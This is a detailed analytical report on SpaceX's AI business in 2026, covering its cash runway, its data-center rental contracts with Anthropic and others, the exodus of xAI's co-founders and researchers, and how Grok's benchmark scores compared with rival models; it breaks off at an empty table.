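The estimates below use both balances. They treat adjusted EBITDA as cash from operations, which overstates the cash somewhat, since in the first half of 2026 adjusted EBITDA was $4.7 billion and cash from operations was $3.5 billion. They assume no new borrowing or share sales, fourth-quarter capital expenditure at the middle of Johnsen's range, and earnings no higher than in the third quarter. In the estimates where revenue grows, SpaceX keeps 60 percent of it as adjusted EBITDA, as in the third quarter.

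| Assumptions for 2027 | Money runs out, starting from $51 billion | Starting from $89 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings stay at the third-quarter level; capital expenditure is $37.5 billion a quarter | March 2027 | July 2027 |
| Revenue reaches $35 billion a quarter; capital expenditure is $37.5 billion a quarter | May 2027 | December 2027 |
| Revenue reaches $35 billion a quarter; capital expenditure is $225 billion for the year | February 2027 | June 2027 |

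The $225 billion figure comes from *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter that keeps a running total of what SpaceX has said it will build. In October, SpaceX raised its target to 13 gigawatts of computing capacity by the end of 2027, which the newsletter estimates would cost at least that much. (Data center operators measure capacity by the electricity the machines draw.) SpaceX had 1.4 gigawatts in June, so it would have to increase its capacity ninefold in eighteen months. It may well miss the target, in which case it would spend less.

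I would not read the dates as forecasts of bankruptcy.

They show when SpaceX would have to raise more money or build less, and it can do either. If it stopped building, its operations would bring in more than they cost. Revenue could also exceed the figures in the table. On the October call, Musk predicted annualized revenue of "somewhere between $500 billion and $1 trillion" by the end of 2027, and at that level SpaceX could pay for its own construction. The company's first-quarter forecast equals about $140 billion a year, so even the lower figure requires revenue to more than triple again within months.

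Analysts expect SpaceX to keep borrowing. Gerut cited analysts' forecasts, compiled by Visible Alpha, that capital expenditure will reach $197.4 billion in 2028 and that debt will rise from $50.7 billion in 2025 to $350 billion in 2029. However, the $50.7 billion figure matches SpaceX's total liabilities, which include customers' prepayments and unpaid bills, and is more than double its actual debt at the time. The 2029 figure may also include liabilities other than debt.

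Lenders may also charge more than they did in June. Bloomberg and Semafor reported in October on a proposed $40 billion financing backed by Nvidia chips, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports $19.593 Billion in Third-Quarter Capital Spending* (2026). Semafor put the expected yield at 7.75 percent, nearly two points above the average on the June bonds. At that yield, interest on $40 billion would be $3.1 billion a year, more than SpaceX's entire operating profit in the third quarter. Bloomberg said turmoil in the credit markets had reopened negotiations, and SpaceX had not announced the deal.

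### Building before the customers arrive

Before the share sale, SpaceX told investors to expect several years of investment before the AI segment made a profit, according to a company fact sheet reported by the financial news service Benzinga. The argument is that SpaceX has to build data centers before it can rent them out. The results so far support this. SpaceX spent about $53 billion on AI facilities and equipment from the start of 2025 through September 2026, and by the end of that period the segment's revenue was running at $30 billion a year. The segment also broke even much sooner than the company had led investors to expect. Patra and Kapadia (2026) noted in *SpaceX postQ* that second-quarter revenue beat analysts' expectations by 14.6 percent, and that the same analysts then sharply raised their forecasts for earnings and capital expenditure.

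Rival laboratories' cash use compares differently with their losses because they have rented most of their computing power. In the first half of 2025, OpenAI had revenue of about $4.3 billion, an operating loss of about $7.8 billion and cash use of about $2.5 billion, according to The Information. Over the same six months, SpaceX's AI segment had revenue of $1.5 billion, an operating loss of $2.5 billion and cash use of about $3.7 billion. The two operating losses were similar relative to revenue. But OpenAI used much less cash than it lost, partly because it pays staff heavily in shares, while SpaceX's AI segment used more cash than it lost because it was buying its computing hardware. The SpaceX figures also include X's advertising, so they overstate xAI's revenue.

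Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month in rent, which is an operating cost for Anthropic and revenue for SpaceX. That is $15 billion a year, nearly five times the entire AI segment's 2025 revenue. A comparison of the two companies' operating results in late 2026 would therefore partly reflect which one owns the buildings, and would be weak evidence of whether Grok or Claude is the better business.

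Critics accept that the revenue is real but doubt that it will last. Craig Moffett, an analyst at the research firm MoffettNathanson, argued in October that the AI boom needs customers outside the technology industry. EconoTimes reported that SpaceX has not disclosed how much of its AI revenue comes from such customers. It also cited an estimate by the research firm Gartner that data center owners need $8.5 trillion through 2030 but can expect at most $3.6 trillion in revenue linked to AI. If Gartner is roughly right, many owners will have capacity they can't rent out at a profit, though the builders with the lowest costs might still do well.

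The Primer Desk, an unsigned research site, made a narrower but stronger objection that either side can end the cloud contracts on 90 days' notice, while SpaceX can't cancel the spending commitments it has made to serve them. SpaceX valued its new second-quarter agreements at $14.1 billion, counting only the period that customers can't cancel. That was less than the $15.8 billion it spent on AI facilities and equipment that quarter. If customers who pay $5 billion a quarter left and SpaceX found no others, the segment would lose almost that much each quarter, compared with $6.4 billion in all of 2025.

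## Does renting data centers to Anthropic mean that xAI has stopped competing?

Renting data centers to Anthropic does not mean that xAI has stopped competing. xAI kept training Grok after the rental began, and Google also rents computing power to Anthropic while competing with it. But the deal now looks less short-term than Musk described. SpaceX could have started asking for its chips back around August 2026. Instead, it rented Anthropic more capacity and postponed the date when either side could leave.

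### Colossus

xAI took 122 days to bring the first group of chips online at Colossus, a data center in a former factory in Memphis, Tennessee. The first part of Colossus II, which has sites in Memphis and in Southaven, Mississippi, took 91 days. SpaceX compares these times with an industry norm of about two years for a 100-megawatt data center, but that norm is for an empty site, and Colossus started with a building. By spring 2026, Colossus and Colossus II together had about one gigawatt of computing capacity.

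Dozens of natural gas turbines helped xAI open Colossus quickly. At first they ran without Clean Air Act permits or pollution controls because xAI classed them as temporary, according to Willison's *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (2026). Civil rights groups protested that the turbines worsened air pollution in a predominantly Black neighborhood, Free Malaysia Today reported.

### The contract and how it grew

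On May 6, Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, the original Colossus, which has more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia chips. It later added capacity in Colossus II, according to a post by its co-founder Tom Brown cited in Verdict's *Anthropic secures SpaceX deal*.

SpaceX disclosed on May 20 that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, when Musk's three years end. The payments would be lower in May and June 2026, and either company could end the deal on 90 days' notice. The three-year total would be nearly $45 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). A year's rent at the full rate would be $15 billion, 4.7 times the AI segment's 2025 revenue.

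SpaceX soon revised its description of the deal. The paragraph that Willison (2026) quoted on May 20 did not limit when either side could give notice. In the amended prospectus of June 1, SpaceX wrote that either side could give notice only after the first three months, and added that Anthropic was getting about 325,000 chips.

The revision explains the 180-day commitment in Musk's post of May 28. Three months plus 90 days' notice is about 180 days.

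The day after Musk's post, the SEC's staff asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing the contracts. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), SpaceX replied that it did not have to, because its business did not substantially depend on them. It argued that either side could end them on short notice and that other customers would readily take the capacity. Investors therefore had to rely on summaries of the contracts.

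Those summaries soon went out of date. In late September, Reuters saw a confidential draft of Anthropic's own prospectus that put the maximum at $84.5 billion, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). The figure had risen to $120.5 billion by the time Anthropic published the document on October 26, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026).

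| Terms as of | Monthly rent | Maximum total | Earliest exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 20, 2026 (SpaceX) | $1.25 billion | about $45 billion | 90 days after notice |
| June 1 (SpaceX) | $1.25 billion | about $45 billion | early November 2026 |
| Late September (Anthropic's draft) | not reported | $84.5 billion | 90 days after notice |
| October 26 (Anthropic) | $3.1 billion at full capacity | $120.5 billion | early April and late May 2027, under two agreements |

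Anthropic expects to have all the capacity in December 2026. It would then pay about $37 billion a year, twice what all of SpaceX earned in 2025.

The end date may have moved as well. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that Anthropic's payments would not reach $120.5 billion until the second half of 2029. Either the agreements now run past May of that year, or Anthropic will spend less than the maximum.

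SpaceX has also found other customers. *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that Google pays $920 million a month and that either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice from 2027. Reflection AI, a startup, agreed in June to pay $150 million a month through 2029, or $6.3 billion in all, according to *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026). Once Anthropic is paying its full rate, the three would pay about $4.2 billion a month, roughly three-quarters of it from Anthropic.

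### The case that xAI surrendered

In May, xAI appeared to be giving up. Musk had called Anthropic "evil" three months earlier and was now renting it an entire data center. The night before the announcement, xAI told developers it would shut down eight Grok models in less than two weeks. Willison wondered whether those models had been running on Colossus 1.

But Willison also called the talk of surrender a misconception, because xAI was keeping the larger Colossus II for its own work. In June, Willison added a correction saying that Anthropic had booked capacity there too, so it matters how much capacity xAI kept.

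SpaceX told investors that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus II and had "sufficient capacity" for both its own models and its customers. It didn't give xAI's share in that passage, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. Colossus 1 has about 300 megawatts for 220,000 chips. At the same power per chip, Anthropic's 325,000 chips would need about 440 megawatts, leaving xAI a little over half of the gigawatt. The newer chips in Colossus II each use more power, so xAI's share may have been closer to half. Half a gigawatt is still more than Colossus 1's total power, so SpaceX's claim was believable in June.

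Whether xAI has stopped competing is harder to assess after the October increase. In May, Anthropic was paying about $3,850 per chip per month. At that price, $3.1 billion a month would rent about 800,000 chips, and the payments from Google and Reflection would cover another 280,000. The real numbers are probably lower, because newer chips usually rent for more. But 凤凰网 reported that Musk's target was just over a million chips at Colossus II by the end of 2026, so customers could be using most of SpaceX's capacity.

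xAI's spending is better evidence that it was still competing. The AI segment spent about $2.2 billion on research in the second quarter, after the Anthropic deal began, which is far more than a company would need just to keep an existing chatbot running.

A company can rent data centers to a rival and still compete with it. Anthropic's main suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and it warned investors that these companies also compete with it and might put their own computing needs first, Forlini reported. Google is both a supplier to Anthropic and a customer of SpaceX.

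Musk made a similar argument in May, when he pointed out that SpaceX launches satellites for its competitors. The comparison is reasonable, because SpaceX does this while running its own satellite network, Starlink. But a chip running Claude can't train Grok at the same time. The rent helps xAI compete only if SpaceX spends it on more chips and uses enough of them for Grok.

### Did xAI simply have chips to spare?

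In Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, said that xAI's Colossus 1 had "capacity that Grok's user base never grew into". Anthropic had too little capacity. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it had planned for tenfold annual growth but was growing at a rate of 80-fold in the first quarter of 2026. Renting out the chips also spared SpaceX a possible multibillion-dollar write-down just before its share sale.

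Axios cited a report in The Information that xAI was using only 11 percent of its chips' potential. A chip can run all day and still do only a small part of the work it is capable of, for example while it waits for data from other chips, so the figure doesn't mean that 89 percent of the chips were switched off. Axios said it was unclear how much of the low figure came from a lack of demand.

Bloomberg reported a more technical reason for the rental in June, according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). SpaceX had tried to connect Colossus 1 to two other sites more than 10 miles away and ran into delays. Colossus 1 also had an aging network and several generations of Nvidia chips, while the newer sites use only the Blackwell generation.

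These faults matter most in training. When thousands of chips train one model together, they constantly exchange results, so a slow chip or connection delays the rest. Answering users' questions is easier to divide among separate groups of machines. Colossus 1 could therefore be a poor place to train Grok and still be useful for running Claude. Krietzberg reported that Anthropic relaxed its usage limits as soon as it announced the deal, which suggests that it wanted at least some of the capacity for existing customers.

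The technical problems and SpaceX's surplus capacity could both be real, although Constantin presented them as alternatives. xAI may have been unable to train Grok efficiently at Colossus 1 and may also have had too few users to fill it. This fits Musk's statement that he was willing to lease the site because training had already moved to Colossus II.

Neither explanation covers the whole deal, though. Colossus 1 held about two-thirds of the chips that Anthropic was renting by June. The rest were in Colossus II, where xAI was training Grok 5.

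### Hardware or models?

Some investors agreed with Diamandis that SpaceX could win on hardware. Tejas Dessai of the fund manager Global X told Krietzberg that the race to develop models "might already be over" and that SpaceX was "doubling down on what is working". The investor Cathie Wood expected the Anthropic deal to help bring in $5 billion to $6 billion or more a year. About a week later, SpaceX disclosed a price at least twice that.

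xAI had revenue of $107 million in the third quarter of 2025, not counting X. At the rate agreed in May, Anthropic pays $3.75 billion a quarter for about half of the computing capacity, so the chips bring in far more revenue when another company uses them.

Training Grok therefore costs xAI more than its accounts show. If xAI uses 100,000 chips for three months to train a new model, it gives up about $1.2 billion in rent at Anthropic's May price, on top of what it pays for electricity and staff. An owner who cared only about profit over the next few years would probably rent out those chips, and Musk's promise to continue with Grok means turning that money down.

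An early draft of SpaceX's prospectus made the hardware business look even better. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports that the draft put the cost of building the first parts of Colossus II at $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry norm. SpaceX deleted the figure before publication and wrote only that its construction costs were "considerably lower" than the norm. The deletion did not change Anthropic's rental terms, because the figure was about construction costs.

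Morningstar's argument that SpaceX could earn back its spending on AI infrastructure in less than a month is far too optimistic, because the deleted figure it used, $2.7 million per megawatt, almost certainly leaves out the chips. At that rate, 440 megawatts would cost $1.2 billion, about one month's rent. But by the end of 2025 SpaceX's servers and networking equipment had cost $22.7 billion. If Anthropic was using 44 percent of that equipment, its share cost about $10 billion, or eight months' rent before electricity and staff. That would still be a very good return on a three-year contract.

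Diamandis's comparison with Nvidia is weaker. Nvidia designs chips that other companies struggle to match, while SpaceX buys those chips and rents them out. SpaceX's main advantages are that it builds quickly and, if the deleted figure is right, cheaply. Speed is most valuable during a shortage, when customers will pay more to avoid waiting.

SpaceX seems to expect those prices to last. It forecast revenue of $300 billion to $500 billion from its computing business once it has 10 gigawatts running, according to 凤凰网. If that is annual revenue, it comes to $30 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt. Anthropic's May contract is about $34 billion per gigawatt, so SpaceX would need to earn roughly the same rate on about ten times the capacity it had that spring.

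### "We might need it back"

Musk wrote on May 28 that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's". SpaceX similarly told the SEC that it had negotiated for the exit clause partly to keep its flexibility. It also told investors that it could move the capacity back to its own projects.

If xAI had badly needed the chips for Grok, SpaceX could have given notice in about August and had them back by early November. Instead, by October it had agreed that neither side could give notice until January 2027 on one agreement and March on the other. SpaceX was adding capacity meanwhile, so it may not have needed the chips it had rented out. But its decisions since May look more like building a rental business than lending out chips until Grok needs them.

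Musk also claimed the right to take the capacity back if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". The contract summary in SpaceX's prospectus mentions only the 90 days' notice.

Anthropic may leave. It is arranging its own data centers, with rent of $125.2 billion over five-year leases, Forlini reported. It can give SpaceX notice from January, but much of its replacement capacity arrives later, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), so it has good reason to stay for most of 2027. After that, SpaceX could get back several hundred thousand chips whether or not Grok needs them. If Bloomberg is right that Anthropic is the unnamed "Customer B" in SpaceX's accounts, it supplied about $5 billion of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, just over a third of the total.

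## Who left xAI, and what did the departures cost it?

In mid-May 2026, The Information reported that more than 50 researchers and engineers who worked on Grok had left since SpaceX bought xAI in February. All eleven of Musk's co-founders had also left, including the head of pre-training, the stage in which a lab builds a new model from scratch. xAI probably lost about a quarter of its researchers in just over three months. One of its most ambitious projects stopped around the same time, and in August SpaceX paid $60 billion for another company to help xAI catch up.

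### What the count of 50 includes

The Information attributed its figure to "several people with knowledge of the moves". The figure combined layoffs, firings and resignations, so it doesn't show how many people chose to leave. Later summaries made this less clear. *SpaceX Faces Talent Drain As 50+ xAI Staff Reportedly Exit For Meta* (Ashraf, 2026) first said that the 50 had left to join other technology firms, then mentioned the layoffs and firings in the next paragraph.

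According to Ashraf's summary, Meta had hired at least 11 people from xAI since February, and Thinking Machines Lab, a startup run by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, had hired at least seven. Anthropic had hired at least two since the start of the year. Others joined different labs or started companies. The people who went to rivals may not all have resigned, since xAI may have dismissed some of them before a rival hired them.

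xAI had about 200 researchers late in 2025, according to the same summary, so 50 departures would be a quarter of them. That share is too high if many of the 50 were engineers whom the figure of 200 leaves out. But The Information counted the co-founders separately, and seven of them left after the February purchase. Adding them brings the total to at least 57, or 28 percent.

Ashraf gave no headcount for May. Without new hires, xAI would have had roughly 145 researchers left, but it was hiring. The count also shows little about seniority, which matters more in a group this small. In early May, xAI lost the leaders of its teams working on coding, Grok's voice and world models (AI models that simulate how a scene changes over time).

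### The eleven co-founders

| Left | Co-founder | Work at xAI or background |
|---|---|---|
| By June 2024 | Kyle Kosic | Infrastructure; returned to OpenAI |
| February 2025 | Christian Szegedy | Former Google engineer |
| August 2025 | Igor Babuschkin | Chief engineer; started a venture capital firm |
| January 2026 | Greg Yang | Formerly at Microsoft; left for health reasons |
| February 9, 2026 | Tony Wu | Led the reasoning team |
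| February 10 | Jimmy Ba | Led research and safety |
| By mid-March | Toby Pohlen | Led Macrohard, the project to automate office work |
| By mid-March | Zihang Dai | An early leader of work on Grok's coding and image tools |
| March 12 | Guodong Zhang | Oversaw image generation |
| March | Manuel Kroiss | Led pre-training |
| March 27 | Ross Nordeen | Musk's operations deputy |

Kosic was the first co-founder to leave xAI. Mathews (2024) reported his return to OpenAI in *One of the original employees at Elon Musk’s xAI has left*, about a year after xAI's launch. The next three departures were spread over a year and a half. Then seven co-founders left in under seven weeks, beginning a week after SpaceX bought the company. Nolan (2026) described the first six departures in *X-odus*. The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026) covered all 11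 and dated Wu's announcement a day later than Nolan did.

People were already leaving xAI before the purchase, though it may have hastened the departures. Over the year before February, the company had also lost its general counsel, chief financial officer and head of product engineering, Nolan reported.

Ba was probably the best-known scientist in the group. In 2014 he co-wrote the paper that introduced Adam, a method AI developers still widely use to adjust a model's internal numbers during training. Wu's team worked on reasoning, a model's ability to work through a problem in steps before it answers. Nordeen had managed technical programs for Tesla's self-driving team and reported directly to Musk, according to The Asia Business Daily's *All 11 xAI Co-Founders Leave Company After Three Years*. Musk therefore lost a trusted manager when Nordeen left. The departures of Ba, Wu and Kroiss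 left xAI without the people in charge of its central research.

Pohlen's departure had the clearest immediate effect. Pohlen left within weeks of taking charge of Macrohard, xAI's project to build an AI agent that could do anything an office worker can do. xAI reportedly put the project on "pause" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*).

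### Why the pre-training lead mattered

Kroiss's exit may have hurt xAI the most, because mistakes in pre-training are hard to undo. In this stage, a model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text, which may take tens of thousands of chips running together for weeks or months. Later stages teach the model to follow instructions, use tools and solve problems, but they build on the pre-trained model.

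A team can't test every choice at full size, so it trains many small models first. It varies the mix of text, the design of the model and how fast the model's internal numbers change, then estimates which settings will still work when the model is a hundred times larger. Some errors show up only in the big run. During that run, chips fail and the model's predictions can suddenly get worse. Someone has to decide whether to carry on, skip some of the data or go back to a saved copy from days earlier.

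A new leader inherits the code, the data and the saved models, but may not know which experiments failed and why, since researchers don't write all of it down. If much of the team leaves with its leader, the lab can still improve its existing model through the later stages of training, but its next model built from scratch will probably take longer or carry more risk. The remaining staff may repeat experiments that their former colleagues had ruled out.

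At Anthropic's May rent, a wasted month on 100,000 chips would cost xAI about $385 million, more than the largest Meta pay package The Next Web reported, which was $300 million over four years for a top researcher. A company with as many chips as xAI could therefore justify paying an extraordinary salary to keep an experienced pre-training lead.

xAI did not lose the ability to train large models altogether. By SpaceX's account, it was training Grok 5 about two months after Kroiss left. Other experienced people had also stayed. 字母榜's *华人AI工程师也搭上了SpaceX的财富火箭* (2026), an article on the Chinese engineers at xAI, named seven core engineers who were still there in June, among them Ronghang Hu, Long Zhao and Ze Liu.

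### Musk's explanation

Musk presented the February departures as part of a reorganization. On February 11, the day after Ba resigned, he told staff that xAI would have four main areas, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026):

- Grok's chatbot and voice product;
- coding;
- Imagine, which makes images and video;
- Macrohard.

"If you are moving faster, you will be the leader," he said.

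Each of those areas lost a leader within about three months. Pohlen had left Macrohard by mid-March, Zhang left image generation on March 12, and the heads of coding and voice left in early May. A planned reorganization doesn't easily explain why the new structure kept losing its leaders, particularly Pohlen, who had only just taken over his project, though it can explain why people whose jobs disappeared left. Musk may have pushed some of the leaders out, but then he would have been replacing them when his plan was only weeks old.

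On March 12, the day Zhang's departure became public, Musk admitted in a post that xAI "was not built right first time around", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026). He compared rebuilding xAI to an earlier rebuilding at Tesla. The post came 29 days after he announced the four areas, so either the February reorganization failed quickly or it never went far enough.

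Musk also apologized to people whom xAI had turned away. "Many talented people over the past few years were declined an offer," he wrote, some without even an interview. He said that he and a colleague were reviewing old applications for promising candidates, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. By apologizing, Musk admitted that xAI had been choosing its staff badly, which is a different problem from outgrowing people who were good at starting companies. The apology also suggests that xAI needed more researchers than it could easily attract.

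### Other reasons people may have left

According to Ashraf's summary, The Information's report pointed to extreme overwork as a likely cause of the departures. The Next Web said that Ba resigned amid reported tensions over demands to improve Grok's performance. According to a Financial Times report that Nolan cited, Musk was also frustrated that xAI's "companions", chatbots with invented personalities, were used less than he expected. But long hours and an impatient owner would have been reasons to leave at any time since 2023, so they can't fully explain why so many people left in the spring of 2026.

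Money fits the timing of the departures better. The February purchase left xAI's shareholders with a stake in a company that planned to list within months. Employees who leave a company normally keep the shares they have earned and lose the rest, so the coming listing made quitting easier to afford for people who had earned most of their shares and gave newer staff a reason to stay. 字母榜 reported that the June listing made more than 4,400 current and former SpaceX employees millionaires on paper, and described it as a chance for the remaining xAI engineers to turn their shares into cash. But the 50 departures all came before the listing, so the prospect of selling shares probably mattered less to those who left than to those who waited.

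Rival offers certainly contributed to the departures, but xAI could have matched even the largest reported one, Meta's $300 million over four years, for a few key people. That is $75 million a year, about a year's rent on 1,600 of Anthropic's 325,000 chips. Matching it for all 11 people who went to Meta would have cost $825 million a year, though few of them can have had offers anywhere near $300 million.

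The moves to Thinking Machines are harder to explain by pay alone. In January, Fortune (2026) wrote that young labs like it couldn't afford many of the large cash packages that Meta and Google offered. Candidates might also see a young startup's shares as riskier than an established company's. Ashraf wrote that Thinking Machines was by then offering substantial pay too, but at least seven people still left a lab that was about to go public for a much less certain one. Some of them probably wanted to leave xAI for reasons other than money.

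Doubts about xAI's strategy may plausibly have driven some of the departures, though the evidence is indirect. The Next Web reported that Musk acknowledged in March that xAI's coding tools couldn't compete with Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Researchers who already thought so had little reason to wait for the rebuild. The decision to rent Colossus 1 to Anthropic can't have driven out the co-founders, because SpaceX announced it more than a month after the last of them left, but it might have influenced the team leaders who left in May.

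One former engineer, Devin Kim, gives a different reason for his exit. He sued xAI and SpaceX in June, alleging that xAI had fired him for raising safety concerns, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Kim says in the complaint that he had warned that Grok might incite discrimination and help spread information about weapons of mass destruction. 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026) reported that he left in September 2025, so he isn't one of the 50. Neither company had commented when that report appeared.

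The Next Web concluded that xAI's problems were organizational, because the founders left just as the company gained access to SpaceX's money and equipment. This is the most convincing general explanation, since it fits Musk's statement in March and accounts for the departures of leaders he had just put in charge. But The Next Web was writing about eleven founders. Many of the other 50 may have left because Musk decided to lay them off or fire them.

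### Was this normal for an AI lab?

AI labs don't publish turnover rates that would allow a direct comparison, and researchers changed jobs often in 2026. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned publicly, some warning of AI's risks, in the same week that Wu and Ba left xAI. Thinking Machines had lost senior researchers a month earlier. Before five more co-founders and most of the 50 had left, Nolan wrote that the scale of the exits at xAI was unusual, though high turnover was common in the industry.

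A few resignations also matter less at a lab with a large research staff than at one with 200 researchers. Losing every co-founder but Musk within three years is striking even without a comparison, because it left no other founder who knew from experience how xAI had built its first models.

### Replacements, and another round of cuts

xAI's first notable hires after the February exits came from the coding company Cursor. In March it recruited Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg, two of Cursor's senior staff, as The Information reported. Then SpaceX bought the whole company. The deal closed on August 15 at a price of $60 billion, about twice the $29.3 billion at which investors had valued Cursor the previous November.

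At about that time, Musk told Cursor's employees that xAI had "fallen behind" and that he wasn't used to losing, according to five unnamed people cited by The Information, whose report is relayed in *Not 'Used to Losing'* (Pearl, 2026). He described the employees as his way of catching up with OpenAI and especially Anthropic. This was a much plainer admission than anything in his May exchange with Diamandis, though he made it in private.

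The price was nearly twelve times what the AI segment had spent on research and development in 2025. Not all of it was a cost of the departures, because SpaceX got a popular product, its customers and its revenue as well as the staff. Musk had also said in March that xAI's own coding tools weren't good enough, so he might have wanted Cursor even if everyone had stayed. But the purchase shows how much he was willing to pay for a working team after xAI had lost several of its own.

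In October, Musk said SpaceXAI would be renamed SpaceXSI after President Trump ordered that AI be called "super intelligence" (Constantin, 2026, *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order*). A month later, the renamed group laid off about 60 people, most of the Grok Imagine team, within roughly a week, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. These layoffs outnumbered the 50 departures that had drawn so much attention in May.

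A few employees stayed to keep Imagine running, and users could still make images and videos with it. The company was moving its resources to coding tools and to Grok Bot, an AI agent, according to 钛媒体's *报道称SpaceX裁撤Grok Imagine视频团队约60名员工，仅留少数人员维持产品*, published on November 13. Management clearly chose these departures, whereas those in the spring were a mix of resignations and dismissals. In February, Musk had reorganized xAI around four areas, including Imagine. By November he was concentrating on coding, where most of the new staff had come from Cursor.

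## How far behind its rivals was Grok, and has the gap closed?

In May 2026 Grok trailed the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on independent tests, and was much further behind in users and business customers. On the tests, it came within two points of the lead in August, then fell back in September as rivals released stronger models and the tests got harder. SpaceX's new AI agent had 800,000 paying users by October, though Musk said they cost too much to serve. The coding tool that SpaceX bought to win over programmers still runs rivals' models alongside Grok.

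### A bigger promise in March

Musk had promised far more in March than he did to Diamandis in May. The forecaster Peter Wildeford had used test results and news reports to rank AI developers. He put Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost level at the top, xAI and Meta about seven months behind them, and the leading Chinese developers about nine months behind. On March 14, two days after saying he was rebuilding xAI, Musk replied that the company would "catch up this year" and then "exceed them all by such a long distance" (Teslarati, *Elon Musk teases crazy outlook for xAI against its competitors*, 2026) that people would "need the James Webb Space Telescope to see who is in second place" (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *xAI to Match Rivals This Year, Then Leap Light-Years Ahead, Says Musk*).

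Teslarati dated this enormous lead to 2029, but the year isn't in the words it quoted, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East wrote only that xAI would get there eventually. If 2029 is right, Musk's March prediction and his May request for three more years are about the same year, and he claimed much less for it in May than he had ten weeks earlier. In March he predicted that nobody would be close to xAI, but in May he left open whether its AI would be the best and promised only that it would be "great". He also stopped mentioning the end of 2026.

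Grok's test scores improved between the two posts, so they don't explain Musk's retreat. The coming share sale might explain it, although he was not very guarded in his other posts that month. The March post is more useful for judging xAI because it includes a deadline and a specific standard.

### Grok 4.3 against the leaders

When Musk wrote to Diamandis, the newest Grok model was Grok 4.3, which xAI had released on April 30. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm, runs the same tests on all the major models and combines the results into an Intelligence Index. Grok 4.3 scored 53, according to the firm's *xAI has launched Grok 4.3* (2026).

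A copy of the ranking from June 7, in MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), puts Grok 4.3 twelfth with a score of 53.2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61.4, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 60.2 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 57.2. Four of the eleven models above Grok were Chinese. Counting only each developer's best model, xAI came seventh, behind those three American companies and Alibaba, MiniMax and Xiaomi. Opus 4.8 took first place on May 28, according to AI Updates' *AI Benchmark Update* (2026), so Grok trailed the leader by seven points on the day Musk posted and by eight two days later.

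Grok 4.3 scored about the same as GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had released in February. On this index, xAI was therefore roughly three months behind OpenAI, less than half the gap Wildeford estimated.

But the index overstated Grok's performance. On June 16 Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to harder tests and gave more weight to agentic work, in which a model carries out a long task by itself using software tools. One test it replaced was a simulated telecom help desk, on which Grok 4.3 had scored 98 percent. On the new version, Grok 4.3 fell to 38 while Opus 4.8 fell only to 56, so the gap between them was now 18 points.

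There had been a sign of this weakness in April, when Grok 4.3 scored 276 points below GPT-5.5 on a test of realistic office tasks, despite gaining 321 points over the previous Grok. The points are Elo ratings, as in chess, and a 276-point gap means a judge comparing the two models' work on a task would be expected to prefer Grok's about one time in six.

xAI hadn't always been behind. When Grok 4 came out in July 2025, it led the same firm's index, slightly ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, as Scientific American reported. This is awkward for Musk's argument that xAI is only three years old. xAI had the top model at the age of two and was seventh among developers at three, so youth can't be the main reason Grok was behind in May.

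### The summer catch-up

Musk had better grounds for confidence than Grok 4.3's score suggested. In late May he disclosed V9, a new model with 1.5 trillion parameters (the internal numbers a model adjusts as it learns), about three times as many as the model then running Grok on X. xAI trained V9 further on data from the coding tool Cursor and released it on July 8 as Grok 4.5. Moon (2026) wrote in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* that it was the first model xAI trained with Cursor.

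Ten days before Grok 4.5's release, Musk said that early tests showed performance "close to, perhaps exceeding Opus", according to IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026). The model came close to Opus but did not exceed it. Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026) reports that it scored 54, 16 points above Grok 4.3, and placed behind Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

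Grok 4.5 held fourth place for about a week. After OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, it was seventh by July 17, judging by the scores in Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026).

On August 12 xAI released Grok 4.6, which scored 61, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and behind only two Anthropic models, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). xAI also charged developers much less, at $6 per million tokens of output (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write), compared with $25 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) described Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg as back in AI's elite after "early obituaries".

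| 2026 | Grok model | Grok's score | Leader's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
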